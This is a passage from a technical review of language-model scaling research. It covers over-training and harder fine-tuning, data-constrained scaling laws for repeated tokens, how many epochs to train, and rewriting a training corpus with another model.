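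The study's two methods were fitted only to the 85 older models. They predicted the over-trained models' results with average errors of 2.8% and 8.4%, and both were somewhat too optimistic. Their forecasts for large models extend to 10^25 operations, about 400,000 times the compute of any run in the study. These forecasts give a developer who plans to sample many answers good reason to run its own tests, but not to rely on a specific ratio.

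### Harder to fine-tune

Developers usually fine-tune a base model on a smaller set of examples before releasing it, often to make it follow instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that long pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining.

The main evidence in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* comes from OLMo-1B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. The base model improved steadily up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on instruction-following examples, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on an instruction-following test and about 2% lower on a reasoning test. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint performed roughly as well as a fine-tuned model with half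 the pretraining. The decline began at around 2.5 trillion tokens. Training the model to handle images produced a similar decline on some general benchmarks, but not on the image task itself.

The effect did not appear in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,500 where the effect appeared. If the threshold were a fixed number of tokens per parameter, which nobody has shown, Llama 3 8B would be just below it, and the median model under 1 billion parameters would be well past it.

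One study trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then disturbed them, first by adding random noise to the parameters and then by fine-tuning. The same disturbance did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Early in pretraining, the base model improves faster than its sensitivity to disturbance grows, but later the sensitivity grows faster. As pretraining gets longer, the loss after the disturbance therefore falls and then rises. The rise starts earlier when the disturbance is larger. Gentler fine-tuning reduces the damage, but it can also limit how much the model learns from the new examples.

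Two replies from 2026 suggest that training methods cause part of the problem. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) traces it to the decay of the learning rate during pretraining. Decay leaves the model at a sharper minimum, where the loss rises more steeply if the parameters move, so fine-tuning makes the model forget more. The final learning rate can't be the whole explanation, though, because Springer and colleagues let it decay to zero in all their small models, and the ones with more pretraining were still more fragile.

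*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests the fine-tuning stage, also on OLMo-1B checkpoints. The usual method switches abruptly from pretraining text to instruction examples. Shifting gradually from one to the other, or mixing some pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, reduced the damage from long pretraining while keeping strong performance on the instruction task. This held when the researchers chose the learning rate that worked best for that task. Similarly, Roberts and colleagues' over-trained models still performed best after fine-tuning, although the best amount of over-training was somewhat lower than for base models.

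## What happens when the data run out before convergence?

The convergence budgets in earlier sections assume that a developer can always find new text. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants give an 8-billion-parameter model a budget of 8 trillion tokens, far more than many languages have. According to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, filtering a public web collection leaves on the order of 100 million tokens of Basque or Slovenian.

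Once a run has used its whole corpus, as Villalobos and colleagues expect the largest runs to do around 2028, extra compute can only go into text the model has already seen or new versions of it. The convergence budget changes because the model learns less from repeated tokens than from fresh ones, and the lowest loss it can reach now depends on the corpus as well as the model. The compute-optimal budget changes too. With unlimited text, a team splits extra compute about equally between parameters and fresh tokens, but on a fixed corpus it has to trade parameters against repetition. Below, U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of epochs, so the run processes D = R × U tokens.

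### What a repeated token is worth

For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters on subsets of the C4 web text, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. They kept Hoffmann and colleagues' formula but replaced D with an effective number of tokens, the amount of fresh text that would have lowered the loss by as much. They assumed that each repeat is worth a constant fraction of the one before. The values then add up as a geometric series, which is approximately

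D_eff = U × [1 + s × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/s))]

where s is a fitted constant. For the first few epochs, D_eff is close to R × U, so repeats are almost as good as fresh text. As R grows, D_eff levels off at U × (1 + s). The fit gave s = 15.4, so no amount of repetition can do better than a single pass over 16.4 times as much fresh text. Four epochs are worth 3.7 fresh ones, and 16 epochs are worth 10.6. With the paper's data exponent of 0.35, four epochs remove about 37% of the training penalty that a single pass leaves, 16 epochs remove 57%, and unlimited repetition removes 63%.

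Under this law, an 8-billion-parameter model can still converge by repeating a limited corpus if the corpus is large enough. The model needs the equivalent of 8 trillion fresh tokens. A corpus of 1 trillion tokens supplies this in about 10 epochs, which takes 29% more compute than training on fresh text. A corpus of 500 billion tokens would take more than 50 epochs, and with fewer than about 490 billion tokens, the model never gets within 2% of its converged loss. This example combines constants from two studies, so only the pattern is reliable: as the corpus shrinks, the convergence budget rises slowly at first, then becomes infinite.

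### Where the four-epoch rule came from

The common advice that a team can repeat its data up to four times comes from comparisons at equal compute. Muennighoff and colleagues trained two models with 8.7 billion parameters, one for a single epoch on 178 billion tokens and another for four epochs on 44 billion. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. They also scored smaller models on 19 language tasks and found no significant difference up to about four epochs, after which scores began to drop.

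Under the rule, a team with a quarter of the text it wants loses very little by training on it for four epochs. The fitted law predicts useful gains up to about 16 epochs, so the rule doesn't imply that training should stop at four.

The law can't predict that repetition will do harm, because D_eff never falls. In the experiments, some models' loss did rise after too many epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues left those outliers out of the fit because their formula couldn't represent them, and they expected suitable regularization to prevent the rise.

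### An effectiveness that depends on the model

A single constant s implies that repetition works equally well for every model and corpus. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tested this with models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, each on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens. They added up to 120 billion *derived* tokens, which were either repeats, for up to 64 epochs, or paraphrases written by another language model. The experiments took more than 250,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Their law is

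L = E + A/N^α + B/(U + η × D′)^β

where D′ is the number of derived tokens and η, the effectiveness factor, is what one derived token is worth relative to a fresh one. A factor of 1 makes a derived token as good as a fresh one, and a factor of 0 makes it worthless. For repetition, η has the same exponential form as before, but s now varies:

s = 56,000 × (U/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

Both exponents are negative, so repeating data helps less for larger models and for models that already have more unique text per parameter. Holding s constant reduces the formula to Muennighoff and colleagues' law, which fitted the repeated runs about 40% worse.

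The law divides training into three regimes. A run is *compute-bound* if repeating the corpus would still lower its loss, *data-bound* if more repetition would barely lower it but fresh text would, and *model-bound* if only a larger model would. The boundaries are the loss after one epoch, the loss after unlimited repetition (the corpus floor), and the converged loss with unlimited fresh text.

The next table shows the gaps between these boundaries for models with 20 unique tokens per parameter, calculated from the published constants. The last two rows are extrapolations beyond the models in the study.

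| Parameters | Unique tokens | Loss that repetition can remove | Loss that only fresh text can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 3 billion | 60 billion | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 8 billion | 160 billion | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The compute-bound regime shrinks quickly as models grow, but a little extra compute after the first epoch helps small models a lot. By these constants, a second epoch gives the 600-million-parameter model nearly half of the total benefit it could get from repetition. Qin and colleagues measured the same effect in a 30-million-parameter model. Starting from a single epoch, more compute lowered the loss much faster than more text did. Later, lowering the loss required both in equal proportion, and eventually fresh text mattered most.

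Convergence can also mean approaching the corpus floor, which takes far fewer tokens. The 600-million-parameter model comes within 2% of its corpus floor after about 5.5 epochs, or 66 billion processed tokens. Coming within 2% of its converged loss on fresh text would take about 8 trillion tokens. With limited data, the run therefore converges about 120 times sooner, but to a loss 17% higher.

Qin and colleagues also recommend training for enough epochs to get 90% of the effective tokens that repetition can yield, a number that falls as models and corpora grow. They conclude that four epochs is right only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 unique tokens per parameter. This is an extrapolation, since their largest model is a fifth of that size. The published constants, which are rounded, give about six epochs at 3 billion parameters and four at 8 billion, so the model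 size at which four epochs is right is uncertain even if their scaling law is correct.

The law's errors are also large compared with the effects it describes. Its typical error on repeated runs was 3.5% of the loss, seven times the 0.5% difference on which the four-epoch rule is based. When Qin and colleagues fitted the law to their two smallest sizes and used it to predict the others, the error was 8%. They acknowledge that η absorbs any error in the fit to the one-epoch runs.

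Convergence on a large corpus is much harder to reach under Qin and colleagues' law than under the earlier one. For the 8-billion-parameter model with 1 trillion unique tokens, s is about 0.6, so training on those tokens with unlimited repetition would be worth only 1.6 trillion fresh tokens. The earlier law, with its constant of 15.4, gives 16.4 trillion. The model can come within 2% of its converged loss only under the earlier law.

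### When more epochs raise the loss

Under both of those laws, repeating text too often wastes compute but doesn't make the model worse. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* with a deliberately small corpus of 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary training settings, a model with 300 million parameters improved at first and then got worse as it repeated the data. Even with the number of epochs tuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million.

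They then tuned weight decay, a form of regularization that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, the loss fell steadily with size, following

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. Here 3.43 is a floor that depends on the corpus and on the training method. The curve has three constants and only four model sizes behind it, though across three random seeds the estimated floor moved by at most 0.02.

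This is a floor for model size, not for training length. Kim and colleagues searched for settings that no single change would improve, and the best runs used 16 epochs for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger ones. So even a heavily regularized model has a best number of epochs.

A different training method can also lower the floor, so the lowest loss this corpus allows depends on the method as well as the text. Kim and colleagues lowered the estimated floor to 3.34 by averaging the predictions of several separately trained 300-million-parameter models, and to 3.27 by also choosing the settings for the group instead of for a single model. They then trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate eight others, and it kept 83% of the benefit.

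Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the rise in loss into the law itself. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. Their simplest law counts repeated tokens as fully as fresh ones but adds a penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(R × U)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

P is a single fitted constant. One more epoch lowers the training penalty by about βB/(U^β × R^(β+1)) and raises the overfitting penalty by P × N/U. The loss is lowest where the two are equal:

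R_min = [βB × U^(1−β) / (P × N)]^(1/(1+β))

Larger models reach this point sooner, and larger corpora delay it. After that, each further epoch makes the model worse. For a model with 250 million parameters and a corpus of 200 million tokens, which is within the range of the experiments, the formula puts the point at about 8 epochs. A more flexible version with four fitted constants, in which the damage grows faster than the number of epochs, also gives about 8.

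Weight decay moves the turning point. Increasing it tenfold, from 0.1 to 1.0, cut P by about 70%. With the lower P, the four-constant version puts the minimum at about 13 epochs for the same model and corpus. But strong weight decay raises the loss of single-epoch runs, so it helps only when a team has enough compute to repeat its text many times.

The additive penalty explained 95% of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58% for Muennighoff and colleagues' form. It also fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' published runs better, including those with up to 64 epochs. Lovelace and colleagues then used each law to choose a model size and number of epochs for a run with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations. Their law gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, and the model reached a perplexity of 17.7. Muennighoff and colleagues' law gave 950 million parameters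 and 7 epochs, for a perplexity of 19.3. Hoffmann and colleagues' law, which counts repeated text as new, gave 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, for a perplexity of 20.4.

This contradicts the advice in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* to increase epochs slightly faster than parameters as compute grows. Lovelace and colleagues traced the conflict to the constants that Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. When they refitted the constants to Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs, the advice reversed. One direct test by Muennighoff and colleagues did support their advice. In it, a model with 27% fewer parameters beat the one that Hoffmann and colleagues' law recommended for 25 billion unique tokens.

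### Floor or turning point?

Muennighoff and colleagues and Qin and colleagues treat convergence on a finite corpus as a floor in the loss, after which more training doesn't help. Lovelace and colleagues instead find a minimum, so training past it makes the model worse. Their view matches the older meaning of convergence, the point where held-out loss stops falling. This definition gives a finite training budget without requiring a tolerance, but the budget also depends on the regularization.

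*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) provides the most direct test, comparing runs on repeated web text with single-epoch runs of the same models. About a quarter of the repeated-data runs ended with a higher loss than the same model had after one epoch on the same text. No law with an effectiveness factor between 0 and 1 can produce that result. A law with an added penalty for repetition fitted all the runs to within 3%, while the effective-token form was off by 13%. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay or dropout, so their results probably overstate how early repetition starts to raise the loss.

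When the corpus size was fixed, the number of epochs that gave the lowest loss varied widely with model size. On 1 billion unique tokens, it was 15 for a model with 127 million parameters and about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the corpus grew in proportion to the model, at 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the number stayed near 4 on web text across a 50-fold range of model sizes. On code, it was between 2.5 and 3.

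Huang and colleagues found no overfitting, but their runs lasted at most four epochs and had at least 12.5 unique tokens per parameter. Their result is compatible with the evidence that repetition eventually raises the loss, at least with the weight decay that most developers use, because most of that evidence comes from models with very little text per parameter.

Studies disagree about how the value of repeated text changes as unique tokens per parameter increase. It falls in Qin and colleagues' law, but Chai and Xiong measured a rise, and it also rises in Huang and colleagues' fitted law. In Huang and colleagues' law, four epochs are worth about 3.5 epochs of fresh text at 20 unique tokens per parameter and 3.8 at 200. For a model with 600 million parameters, Qin and colleagues' constants give 3.1 at 20 and 2.3 at 200.

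Chai and Xiong's explanation is that Qin and colleagues inferred the value of a repeat from a fitted curve instead of reading it from measured single-epoch runs. Where that curve is nearly flat, an error of a few thousandths of a bit per byte can greatly change the inferred value. When Chai and Xiong fitted a curve to their own runs and inferred the values from it, the trend disappeared. This casts doubt on Qin and colleagues' claim that larger corpora need fewer epochs.

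The table compares the number of epochs under the two laws, using the four-constant version of Lovelace and colleagues' law.

| Parameters | Unique tokens per parameter | Epochs for 90% of the possible gain, Qin and colleagues | Epochs at the lowest loss, Lovelace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 600 million | 200 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3 billion | 20 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| 3 billion | 200 | 2.8 | 8.1 |
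| 8 billion | 20 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| 8 billion | 200 | 2.2 | 5.4 |

At 20 unique tokens per parameter, the two laws recommend almost the same number of epochs, though they disagree about what happens afterwards. At 200, their recommendations differ by a factor of two to four. Every value in the last column is an extrapolation, because Lovelace and colleagues' repeated runs had at most about 8 unique tokens per parameter. A team with a corpus of ordinary size for its model can use four epochs as a cautious default under either law. The evidence here does not support a precise number of epochs for a model with billions of parameters and hundreds of unique tokens per parameter.

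### The compute-optimal budget on a fixed corpus

If a team can choose the model size, a fixed corpus also limits how much compute is worth using. Chai and Xiong used their fitted law to calculate the best split of compute between model size and epochs. As compute grows, the best values of both grow roughly as its square root. The best run processes 16 to 24 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, compared with about 25 when all the text is fresh. Because repeated tokens are worth a little less than fresh ones, slightly more of the compute should go into parameters.

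When data are limited, more compute lowers the loss only up to a point. With 500 million unique tokens, the predicted loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, or about 2.6 × 10^18 operations. Within the range studied, using more compute than this raises the loss, however it is spent. Doubling the corpus moves the minimum to 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs.

Until added parameters start to hurt performance, the exact division of compute between model size and training tokens hardly matters. A team that treated repeated text as new would choose a model up to a fifth too small and lose at most 0.002 bits per byte. The point where larger models start to do worse depends on the training recipe. Kim and colleagues' heavily regularized models kept improving with size at 0.14 unique tokens per parameter, far past the point where Chai and Xiong's law predicts that they would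 get worse.

### Rewriting the text instead of repeating it

A team can also use extra compute to have a language model rewrite its corpus, for instance as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. Qin and colleagues found that small models with little text learned more from paraphrases than from repeated text. Extrapolating from their results, they predicted that paraphrasing would stop helping at 7 billion parameters. They didn't count the compute needed to write the paraphrases.

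In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters on a fixed corpus of 5 billion tokens. When trained only on repeats of this corpus, the models overfitted once the budget exceeded about three epochs. For each model, they also trained a rewriter of the same size on the same corpus, then fine-tuned it on 7 million tokens of examples rewritten by a stronger model. At every size, the best mixture of original and rewritten text beat the best run on the original text alone. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewritten tokens rose from 13% at a budget of three epochs to 71% at 24 epochs.

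They also trained a 22-billion-parameter model with about a third of its tokens rewritten. It reached 0.983 bits per byte on a broad set of test texts, compared with 1.061 for a model trained with the same compute but no rewrites. This is evidence against the predicted cutoff at 7 billion parameters, but it isn't a clean test, because fresh text was plentiful and the outside model that wrote the rewrites had trained on far more code than the corpus contained. Code improved most, from 1.106 to 0.694, so some of the gain probably came from the rewriter's earlier training. The 3-billion-parameter result is better evidence that rewriting can lower the corpus floor, because that rewriter had learned almost everything from the same 5 billion tokens.
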